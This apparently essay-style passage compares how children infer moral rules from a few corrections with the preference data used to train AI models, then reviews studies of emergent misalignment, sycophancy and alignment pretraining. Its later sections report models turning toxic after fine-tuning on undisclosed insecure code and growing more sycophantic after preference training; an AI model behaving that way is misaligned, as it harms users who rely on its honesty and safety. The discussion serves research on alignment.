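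Examples are common, though, because small children often harm each other both as a means and as a side effect. A boy may push his sister aside to reach a toy, or he may grab the toy knowing that she will fall. Even if only one in 100 of the moral corrections at Dahl's rate concerned harm as a side effect, a child would have received about 100 such corrections by her fourth birthday, along with thousands about other kinds of harm. The one in 100 is an invented figure, because none of the counts of correction at home or school separates harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Whether 100 examples would be enough depends on how well the child generalizes from them.

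Children also get a related lesson from accidents, as when a parent tells a crying child "he didn't mean to". A foreseen side effect differs from an accident, since Denise knows that the person on the side track will die, but a child who has learned to excuse accidents might partly excuse foreseen side effects too. That would produce a weak preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means, much like the 17-point gap between Ned and Oscar.

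Nativists could strengthen their case by using existing recordings to compare how parents, victims and onlookers responded when a child hurt somebody as a means to an end and when the harm was a foreseen side effect. If people responded the same way to both, and the children still judged harm as a means to be worse, that judgment would be hard to explain by general learning.

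## How much can be learned from a few examples

A child may be able to work out a moral principle from what gets people into trouble, without anybody stating it. Shaun Nichols and colleagues argue that a learner can infer subtle moral rules from a few examples through ordinary statistical reasoning, without an innate moral grammar. Their main test case is the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. Most people think it's worse to trip somebody than to say nothing about a loose step, though few parents explain the difference to their children.

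### The size principle

Three- and four-year-olds seem to reason correctly from examples when they learn words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment in which children heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian and took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians. This inference makes sense because three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog".

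Statisticians can explain this with the size principle. When several hypotheses fit all the examples, each new example gives the most support to the hypothesis that allows the fewest possibilities. If the examples are a random sample of the cases a rule covers, the probability of seeing a particular set of *n* examples is:

p(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ

A small difference in how well two rules predict each example soon becomes large, because it multiplies with every new example. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives the example of a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting a number below 6. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but a 6-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as a 10-sided one.

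Suppose a girl called Tess is trying to work out whether her family follows the narrow rule "don't cause harm" or the wide rule "don't cause harm or allow it", and that the narrow rule covers half as many cases. Each example of her parents objecting to harm that somebody caused favours the narrow rule 2 to 1, so five examples favour it 32 to 1. If Tess began by thinking the wide rule four times as likely, she ends up thinking the narrow one eight times as likely.

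| Examples of harm caused | Odds | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 for the wide rule | 20% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 for the wide rule | 33% |
| 2 | Even | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 for the narrow rule | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 for the narrow rule | 80% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 for the narrow rule | 89% |

Nobody has told Tess that allowing harm is acceptable. But if her parents scold her even once for watching the baby crawl towards the stairs, she has to give up the narrow rule that forbids only causing harm, however many earlier examples supported it.

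Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in a similar way. In May's example, one pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make a classmate cry. The harm people intend is only part of the harm they foresee, so a child who sees people get into trouble only for intended harm should infer a rule against intended harm alone.

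This explanation is less convincing, because adults surely object to some foreseen side effects too. If a father tells off his son for knocking his sister over while grabbing a toy, the boy has an example that the narrow rule doesn't cover. The simple calculation would then lead him to a rule against both kinds of harm, with no reason to think either is worse. To learn that harm as a means is worse, he'd have to notice how strongly people object as well as whether they do. Lopez suggests that children could learn about acts and omissions partly this way, since a child may get a harsher telling-off for taking a classmate's cookie than for not sharing his own.

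### Teaching adults new rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) tested whether adults learn rules as the size principle predicts. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes experiments in which people saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example was an act that caused some outcome, people applied the rule to other such acts, but not to someone who failed to prevent the outcome. They applied it to such failures only when the examples had included them.

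*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for people to settle on the narrow rule. The size principle can't fully explain this, because Tess still favoured the wide rule 2 to 1 after one example. People who settle on the narrow rule that quickly must have been inclined towards it already.

That inclination could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols think people learn it. Most of the rules people know forbid doing something, so they expect the next rule to do the same. Ayars and Nichols call this kind of expectation about a class of rules an "overhypothesis", and ran three experiments to test whether they could change it. In one, people first learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome or three that forbade producing it. Those who learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think a new rule also forbade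 allowing something. In another, three rules of this kind had more effect than one. In the last, people who had seen examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that a few examples can shift what adults expect of a rule, but not how that expectation began. An innate expectation could also change with experience, and these adults had been learning rules since they were toddlers.

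### Acts and omissions in what parents say

If children learn the distinction in this way, most of their examples must be about acts. Nichols looked for evidence in recorded conversations with children. According to May, the recordings and everyday experience suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. A parent says "don't break your sister's tower", but hardly ever "don't let anyone break your sister's tower".

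*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites Cole Wright and Bartsch's study of two children's conversations as evidence that young children rarely get explicit instruction about moral rules, and that the instruction they do get is usually "no!" or "don't!" These words are nearly always a response to something the child is doing, so a parent has little reason to say them to a boy who sits quietly while his brother cries.

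The counts of correction in homes can't confirm this, because Dahl's observers logged only objections to things the child was doing, so a failure to help could easily have gone unrecorded. Parents do object to some omissions, such as when a child won't share his biscuits. May points out that adults also often wrong each other by omission, for example by leaving debts unpaid or forgetting birthdays. Nichols's theory can allow for this, since a child who hears complaints about omissions should infer a wider rule that covers them. But children then have to learn where the distinction between acts and omissions applies, rather than assume that omissions are harmless.

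### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington and colleagues tested whether children use the size principle to work out who a rule is for. They told 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8 about two groups on an island, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Some members of each group wore ribbons. In a video, four ribbon-wearers from one group were each said to be breaking a rule. The participants then decided whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers in the other group.

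If the rule applies to everyone, four examples in a row from the group in the video would be a striking coincidence when that group makes up a fifth of the islanders, but hardly surprising when it makes up four fifths. The table compares people's answers with the predictions of a simple model that initially treats a rule for one group and a rule for everyone as equally likely.

| Group's share of the island | Model's probability that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group | Children who did |
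|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults and 7- and 8-year-olds responded to the size of the group in the right direction. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence. When the group was a fifth of the island, 66% of their answers extended the rule to the other group, compared with 38% of the older children's answers. However, the younger children who could put the rule into words did take the size of the group into account.

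Partington and colleagues think people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose the percentage of adults who applied the rule widely equals a typical adult's confidence that it was wide. Adults would then have to have started with odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the wide rule when the group was large, 10 to 1 when it was half the island, and 240 to 1 when it was small. They had no reason to start with such different odds. It seems more likely that people respond to such evidence much more weakly than they should under the formula.

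The younger children's answers are a problem for a theory of how children acquire moral distinctions, because preschoolers already make some of them. The Dalmatian experiment suggests that the younger children are capable of the reasoning. They may expect rules to apply to everyone, like the 3-year-olds who infer a general rule from one adult's action. The island experiment also didn't test the distinction between acts and omissions.

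In *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir pooled studies of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. They argued that researchers wrongly call children biased when their answers differ from random guessing. Researchers should instead compare the answers with what the evidence made most probable. By that standard, the children's answers were mostly appropriate.

### A fuller theory

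In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols offers statistical explanations of several other features of morality, including the assumption that people may do whatever no rule forbids. A child whose parents teach her mainly by telling her what not to do could infer that everything else is allowed.

Another is the belief that some rules hold everywhere and others only locally. May illustrates this with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can make sense of the disagreement by concluding that the seasons depend on where you are. Similarly, a child who finds that everyone condemns stealing, but that people disagree about marrying cousins, may conclude that only stealing is wrong everywhere. Nichols had earlier attributed the distinction between moral and conventional rules largely to emotion. According to May, Nichols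 still considers emotion essential to normal moral thinking, but gives reasoning the larger role in this book.

Nichols also argues that reward and punishment alone couldn't teach children the rules they know, and that parents can just tell children the rules. May partly disagrees, because parents seldom spell out the exceptions. A child who hears that lying is wrong may discover that white lies are different by noticing that nobody gets punished for them and that they don't hurt much.

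### What the learner starts with

Tess began with two possible rules and only had to choose between them. She already understood what it means to cause or allow something. The size principle doesn't explain where the possible rules or these concepts come from. A child who has no concept of intention can't consider a rule against intended harm.

Children need the concepts of cause and intention to use a spoon or guess what their mother is reaching for, as well as to judge people, so nativists would be going too far if they called this starting equipment the innate part of morality. Lopez accepts that children probably have innate social abilities, including some that help them learn norms, but doubts that these are specific to morality. A better objection is that ordinary morality contains far more than two candidate rules. People make allowances for self-defence, honest mistakes, provocation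 and reasonable risks, and the experiments don't show that children could find all these exceptions by statistical learning.

A learner can misjudge which rules others follow even when the correct rules are among those it considers. In the computer simulation in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), artificial agents watched others and calculated which of a given set of rules those others were following. The agents learned a diverse range of rules efficiently, including some that others followed only occasionally, such as a duty to clean a dirty river. But when a rule was hard to satisfy and others unintentionally broke it, the agents often concluded that the rule didn't exist. The paper also describes the risk of the opposite mistake, in which a learner infers that a rule forbids something because nobody happens to do it.

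### Corrections aren't a random sample

Lopez says that the inference depends on the learner expecting the examples to be random and representative. Parents' corrections are neither random nor representative. A mother may hear a slap from the next room but never find out that her son saw his sister's coat fall in the mud and left it there. If Tess knew that her parents would notice only harm that people cause, whichever rule they believed in, her examples would give her no reason to prefer the narrow rule, and she would still favour the wide one 4 to 1 after a thousand examples.

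In less extreme cases, Tess would just need more examples. Suppose that 90% of her parents' corrections would be about harm caused even if they believed in the wide rule. Each example would favour the narrow rule by only 1.11 to 1, and she would need 33 examples instead of five to reach 8 to 1. If the figure were 99%, she would need 345. At Dahl's rate of moral correction, a toddler would receive 33 in about 50 waking hours and 345 in about five weeks.

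The number of corrections is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, though the calculation assumes that each one provides new evidence. A child who has already heard "don't hit your sister" 39 times learns very little from hearing it again.

If a child mistakenly treated thousands of corrections for hitting as separate random examples, she should become more and more certain that the rule is only about hitting, and that biting and teasing are fine. The size principle helps a learner find an exact rule quickly by discouraging her from generalizing beyond the examples. This is a reason to doubt that a few corrections will generalize by themselves to many new situations. The child needs varied examples, or a reason such as "it hurts her", to see that a rule against hitting is part of a wider one.

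### Learning a rule without seeing the point of it

*Learning social rules* accepts that Nichols's participants reasoned sensibly, but objects that moral rules shouldn't be as arbitrary as the ones they learned. A learner who only inferred the rules other people enforced could never improve them. For example, someone raised under a law that lets only men vote could infer exactly whom it covers, but to see what's wrong with it, she would have to ask what voting rights are for and whether that purpose gives any reason to exclude women.

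May makes a related point about Americans' growing acceptance of gay people. Many seem to have changed their minds because they loved a relative who came out, and couldn't reconcile that love with their disapproval of other gay people. They were reasoning about consistency, which had little to do with counting examples of rule-breaking.

A child can also know a rule and not care about it. Nichols answers that people are built to follow rules in general, so even a basic mental representation of a rule brings some motivation to follow it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) describes evidence that conforming can be rewarding. When adults rated things such as faces or music and then learned that other people agreed with them, the brain's reward system became active, while disagreement activated areas that process punishment.

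Wanting to agree with others could explain why people follow even pointless rules, but it isn't the same as wanting to spare others pain. The motivation can also be weak, as it was for the children in Smith and colleagues' experiment who said they should share equally and then didn't. And if the motivation comes from how people are built, another kind of learner could infer the same rules without wanting to follow them.

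### Language models as a test

Researchers can use a language model to test whether a learner needs innate moral principles, because nobody builds a moral grammar into it before pretraining. May suggests that Nichols's theory could lose support if AI systems fail to learn moral rules under the conditions children face. Success under those conditions would be evidence for the theory.

Large models do make many of the relevant judgments. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Current models can also distinguish Denise's switch from Frank's shove and can name the principle of double effect, which most of Hauser and colleagues' participants could not name. So a learner without a built-in moral grammar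 can learn these distinctions, at least well enough to answer questions about them.

This doesn't show that a child could learn them from what she hears. Developers train large models on trillions of words, and even in Hart and Risley's most talkative families, a child would take about 90,000 years to hear one trillion. The text also includes many discussions of trolley problems and philosophers' explanations of double effect, so a model can learn from explicit statements of a principle that parents can't put into words. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, which makes it harder to tell what it learned from the text alone.

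Models trained on much less text would be a fairer test. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. At the rates Hart and Risley recorded, a child would hear 100 million words in 9 to 31 years, and 10 million in one to three. The competition has mainly tested grammar and general language skills, so a good score doesn't show that a model can distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect.

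The closest result on moral learning comes from Ramezani and colleagues' program, which did little better than guessing when trained only on family conversations. However, the program was a very weak learner. A better experiment would train a capable model on about as much ordinary talk and stories as a child encounters, with no discussion of moral philosophy, and then test it on pairs of cases like Ned's and Oscar's.

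If the model's moral judgments matched people's, it would be much harder to argue that children's input is too poor. A failure would be less informative because children, unlike the model, can also see the victim's face, and can push someone and find out what happens.

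## Comparison with the data used to train AI preferences

On the middle estimate, a child receives about 88,000 pieces of moral feedback, including praise, by age 18. AI developers train their models on between about 80,000 and tens of millions of preference comparisons, but most of these concern helpfulness, accuracy or style. A child can therefore receive more feedback than a model or far less, depending on which comparisons we count and in what unit.

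### Early datasets, 2022 to 2023

In the first large projects, people made the judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so they made between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total.

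Anthropic collected 118,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 44,000 about harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of two answers. At one stage, roughly 20 people, a group not much bigger than an extended family, had produced about 80% of the data.

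Meta collected far more. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons about helpfulness and safety, which Meta combined with 1.5 million from public datasets. The models trained on this data to score answers were still improving when Meta stopped collecting it.

### Recent datasets, judged mostly by models

The largest well-documented set from 2025 has 40 million comparisons, about 28 times as many as Meta's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered it from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained their models on 26 million of the comparisons. Over 99% of the 40 million contain text written by language models. Fewer than a million went through the stage in which people checked some of the labels and guided the AI judges. Models sorted the rest without further human supervision.

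The best-documented recent model is probably Olmo 3, from the nonprofit institute Ai2, which has published the preferred and rejected answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 259,922 comparisons for the chat version of the model and 200,000 for a version that reasons at length before answering. People judged none of them. For about half of the chat comparisons, the developers assumed that an answer from a large model was better than one from a model about 50 times smaller. For nearly all the rest, a GPT model picked the better answer. GPT-4o similarly rated the comparisons for an earlier Ai2 model, Tulu 3, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026).

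Other developers mix the two kinds of judgment. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 comparisons, some human and some generated. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia trained a large language model to compare answers and used it as the judge. A modest number of human judgments can reach a model indirectly this way, by training a judge that makes as many new judgments as the developer wants.

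Human judgments are still plentiful on internet forums, where people vote on each other's answers. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) lists 26.8 million comparisons from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, but votes on technical answers reveal little about kindness or fairness. More votes may not help much with values either. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. As the data grew, the models got better at spotting deceptive answers, and the larger ones got better at judging factual questions, but the models didn't get steadily better at predicting subjective preferences.

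The leading laboratories disclose much less about their current models. In 2022, Anthropic reported how many comparisons it had and who made them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey, points out that Anthropic also reported discarding the comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now generally describe their training data in a few sentences, without giving the number of comparisons or the share that people judged. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both public, describe the values the companies train their models towards, but not how much feedback that training takes. The figures for Olmo 3 may therefore be a poor estimate for GPT-6 or Claude.

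### How many comparisons concern values

Few of the prompts in these datasets ask about right and wrong. OpenAI's contractors marked 1.1% of the InstructGPT training prompts as requesting a moral judgment and 6.9% as containing sensitive content. In Anthropic's 2022 data, 27% of the comparisons were about harmlessness. Liu and colleagues sorted their comparisons by type of task and had no category for safety or values; 73% of the comparisons were requests for information or help with code.

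About 10% (27,000) of the prompts for the chat version of Olmo 3 came from safety datasets, as did 6% of those for the reasoning version. Researchers found that moral messages made up almost the same share of parents' corrections of toddlers, but this is a coincidence. Some safety prompts ask for help with harmful acts such as a cyberattack, while others only sound dangerous and test whether the model refuses too readily.

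The label on a safety prompt doesn't always express a value either. Where Ai2 assumed that the large model's answer was better, the label records only which model wrote it. If the small model refused to help with a burglary and the large one gave useful tips, training would favor the tips. Nvidia avoided this problem for the safety data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) by deciding in advance that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one if the request is harmful, and an ordinary answer beats a refusal if the request is harmless.

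Some comparisons that seem to be about helpfulness also teach values. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, so some of its 118,000 helpfulness comparisons were partly about honesty. *Value Imprint* (2024) used classifiers to identify the values in such datasets and found mostly information-seeking and knowledge, with prosocial values underrepresented. A reasonable guess is that about one comparison in ten concerns how to treat people, though the share could be 1% in one dataset and over 25% in another.

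### Events, bits and words

The table compares childhood with AI training in three units. An event is one piece of feedback or one comparison.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information. In the table, most feedback to the child counts as one bit. A parent's correction with an explanation counts as four, which is enough to pick out one rule from 16. The table's figures assume that parents explain 41% of their corrections, as the mothers in Dahl's study did.

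Word counts are the hardest to compare. The table uses 7.4 words for each piece of feedback a child receives, which is the length of two short utterances. For each preference comparison used to train an AI, it includes the conversation so far and both answers, based on the average lengths in *Llama 2* and the assumption that a token is three quarters of a word.

| | Events | Bits | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
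| Child, moral feedback | 88,000 | 145,000 | 650,000 |
| Anthropic 2022, harmlessness | 44,000 | 44,000 | 6.6 million |
| Olmo 3 chat version, safety prompts | 27,000 | 27,000 | Unknown |
| Child, all correction and praise | 780,000 | 1.1 million | 5.8 million |
| Olmo 3 chat version, all comparisons | 260,000 | 260,000 | Unknown |
| Llama 2, Meta's own comparisons | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 1.1 billion |
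| Skywork-Reward-V2, comparisons used | 26 million | 26 million | Unknown |
| Child, all speech addressed to the child, and sight | No count | 3,300 trillion | 58 to 200 million |
| Olmo 3, pretraining text | No count | 100 trillion | 4.5 trillion |

In the first three rows, the child gets two to three times as many events as the models and at least three times as many bits. But the child gets only a tenth as many words as Anthropic's model, because feedback like "don't hit" is much shorter than two full answers from a chatbot. Most of the words in those answers don't express a judgment, so the word count overstates how much feedback the model gets.

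If we count feedback on every subject, the child gets three times as many events as the chat version of Olmo 3, but only a thirty-third as many as the Skywork models. The ranking therefore depends on which dataset we choose, even when the unit stays the same.

These bit totals are closer to upper limits than to measurements, and both could fall by a factor of 20 or more once we allow for noise and repetition. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model should learn the researchers' opinion, and they agreed equally often about harmlessness, each comparison carried about 0.05 bits, or 2,200 bits in all. The childhood total shrinks because so much of the feedback is repetition. If 88,000 pieces of feedback teach only 300 different lessons (an invented figure), each picking out one rule from 16, they carry 1,200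 bits.

The last two rows add what the learner takes in without anyone judging its conduct. *Olmo 3* reports that the base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. That is more than 20,000 times as many words as the most talkative of Hart and Risley's families would say to a child in 18 years. If one word in 1,000 came from a passage about how people treat each other, the training data would still include 4.5 billion words on the subject.

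If sight is counted, the child again receives more data than Olmo 3. A common estimate is that one human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which adds up to 3,300 trillion bits over the waking hours of an 18-year childhood. Even at 17 bits a token, enough to distinguish about 100,000 possible tokens, all of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes to about 100 trillion bits. This doesn't mean that children get 33 times as much moral information, because most of what they see is walls, floors and furniture.

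### How few examples can change a model

We learn little from counting examples unless we also know how many a model needs. Some recent experiments suggest that about a thousand can be enough to make a model refuse most harmful requests. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a small model gave unsafe answers 2.75% of the time after training on 600 safety examples, 1% after 1,000, and 0.7% after 1,800. Models that also handle images may need more. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that a model's average safety score rose from 88 with 1,000 comparisons to 96 with 20,000, and by only about one more point with the full dataset.

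A child has probably received 1,000 moral corrections well before her second birthday, and she may still bite her brother. But the models' task was much easier, because they only had to answer written requests like those in their training data and had no incentive to answer badly.

Preference training also changes behaviour that the comparisons hardly mention. *How Language Models Learn Taste* searched the 260,000 Olmo 3 comparisons for the brands that the model came to pick and found them in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer, yet the training changed which brands the model picked. When asked to choose a sauce, a small version of Olmo 3 picked pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after training on example answers and 67% after preference training. Tulu 3's brand choices moved 8 percentage points towards those of GPT-4o, the model that had rated its training data,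 though the true shift could be as small as 2 points.

Something similar happened with sycophancy, a trait that matters more. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a small Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference training. The increase was larger when researchers trained the model only on comparisons between a large and a small model's answers than when they trained it only on comparisons that GPT had judged.

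The share of comparisons about values matters less than it seems, given these results, because a model can pick up a judge's tastes, and perhaps its values, from comparisons about algebra and travel plans. Children may do the same when they notice what their parents admire in films or complain about in traffic. Such indirect learning also makes it harder for developers to know what they are teaching a model. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, wrote that a preference dataset is "effectively 'programming' the model", but that nobody can simply read the instructions it implies.

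### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family showed the strongest effects.

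Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the assistant supplied for educational purposes. Since the code in the second control was also insecure, the flaws alone can't explain the change. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

This suggests that a small dataset can select a character the model can already imitate. Pretraining on text by and about helpful doctors, con artists, bullies and saints teaches a model to imitate all of them. Later training only has to select one, which takes very little information, since ten bits are enough to pick one of about 1,000 equally likely characters. Even at 0.05 bits each, 200 comparisons would supply those ten bits, although a real model wouldn't use them so efficiently.

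Studies of changes inside the models give this reading some support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tracked features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers can often interpret. Only 7% to 27% of them shifted when researchers trained models on good or bad examples. After the bad examples, features linked to manipulation and sarcasm became more active, while those linked to refusals and empathetic language became less active. But most of the features that shifted furthest had no obvious connection with good or bad conduct.

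Researchers have also interfered with the supposed character directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a pattern of activity associated with a bad persona throughout the training reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Blocking a random pattern barely helped. But in another experiment, pushing a model away from the bad persona during a more thorough kind of training raised the rate from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training overcompensated. So if such training selects a character, developers can't yet reliably control which one.

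Other researchers doubt that the model is selecting a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training.

The size of the effect also varies widely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 300-fold rise in misaligned answers for GPT-4o but only a tenfold rise for Qwen-2.5, a model with downloadable weights. Rao and colleagues (2026), who repeatedly made models misaligned and then repaired them, argue that the evidence for both the damage and the repair is less robust than earlier papers reported.

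Emergent misalignment is a reason to be less encouraged that models need few labels. If 6,000 examples of bad code can make a well-behaved model hostile, its good behaviour wasn't very secure. Nobody has tried the equivalent on children, but a teenager who learns to cheat at cards doesn't usually start recommending violence. If that difference is real, something besides past feedback must be keeping the teenager's other values in place. This could be an innate concern for other people, or the friends and relatives who would object.

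### Training on documents about good conduct

Developers can also try to choose a model's character in advance, by adding documents about good conduct to its training data before they train it on comparisons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared several kinds of text about AI and found that documents showing an AI behaving well in situations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour more than general stories about virtuous AIs did. This counts against the idea that a model, or a child, can learn what to do in a crisis from a good role model in an ordinary story, though the researchers say the question needs more work.

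Such training works better in some circumstances than in others. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one study found that training an AI on documents about its constitution improved its conduct as an agent on tests it hadn't trained for, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. A second found that documents about the intended standards affected how a model generalized from examples it saw afterwards. A third found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. But OpenAI's own experiment found no difference on its more realistic tests.

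The second finding is the most relevant to childhood. If training on text about a standard changes what a model learns from later examples, a model trained on the right text can learn more from the same number of labels. A child who has heard many stories about fairness may likewise learn more from being told "give it back" than a child who has heard none. Timing may matter too, since *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites evidence that documents about good conduct are somewhat less effective near the end of pretraining than throughout it.

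### Two readings of the comparison

These figures can support opposite conclusions. Optimists can argue that children and models both need few labels because they have already learned most of what they need, children from watching and listening and models from pretraining. On this view, the size of a dataset matters much less than what the learner already knew, and a model that has read trillions of words should be at least as easy to teach as a toddler.

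Sceptics such as Byrnes and Yudkowsky reply that children have evolved social drives that models lack. If 60,000 corrections work on a child only because of those drives, knowing that a model was given 60,000 comparisons, or 26 million, doesn't help us predict whether it will turn out equally decent.

The optimists would need to show that pretraining reduces the number of comparisons a model needs to behave well. They could train two models on the same comparisons after removing most discussion of people's conduct from one model's pretraining text. If the optimists are right, that model should need many more comparisons to behave equally well. *Alignment Pretraining* ran a related experiment, but it varied what models read about AI rather than about people.

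The optimists would also have to show that the selected character lasts. A model that is honest in a chat but behaves badly under pressure, or after training on 6,000 examples of bad code, has learned less than most adults. To extend the argument to children, they would need evidence of children who saw and heard plenty of good conduct, received very little correction and grew up decent. The Aka are probably not an example, because although they explain little, their infants seem to receive about as many moral corrections as American toddlers.

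Hardly anyone disputes that children have social drives. The sceptics need to show that these drives do something that pretraining can't replace. One test would be to compare children who get similar feedback but differ in how much other people's distress bothers them. If those who are less bothered learn the rules equally well but break them whenever nobody is looking, the drives contribute something that feedback alone can't.

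That would still leave open whether a model could get a substitute for the missing drives from human text, since Byrnes accepts that models pick up some approval-seeking from it. So the sceptics would also have to find situations in which people usually behave decently and models don't, such as when cheating would benefit them and nobody would find out. They would then have to show that the gap remains however many comparisons developers add. If another 10,000 comparisons closed it, the cause would have been a shortage of data rather than missing drives.
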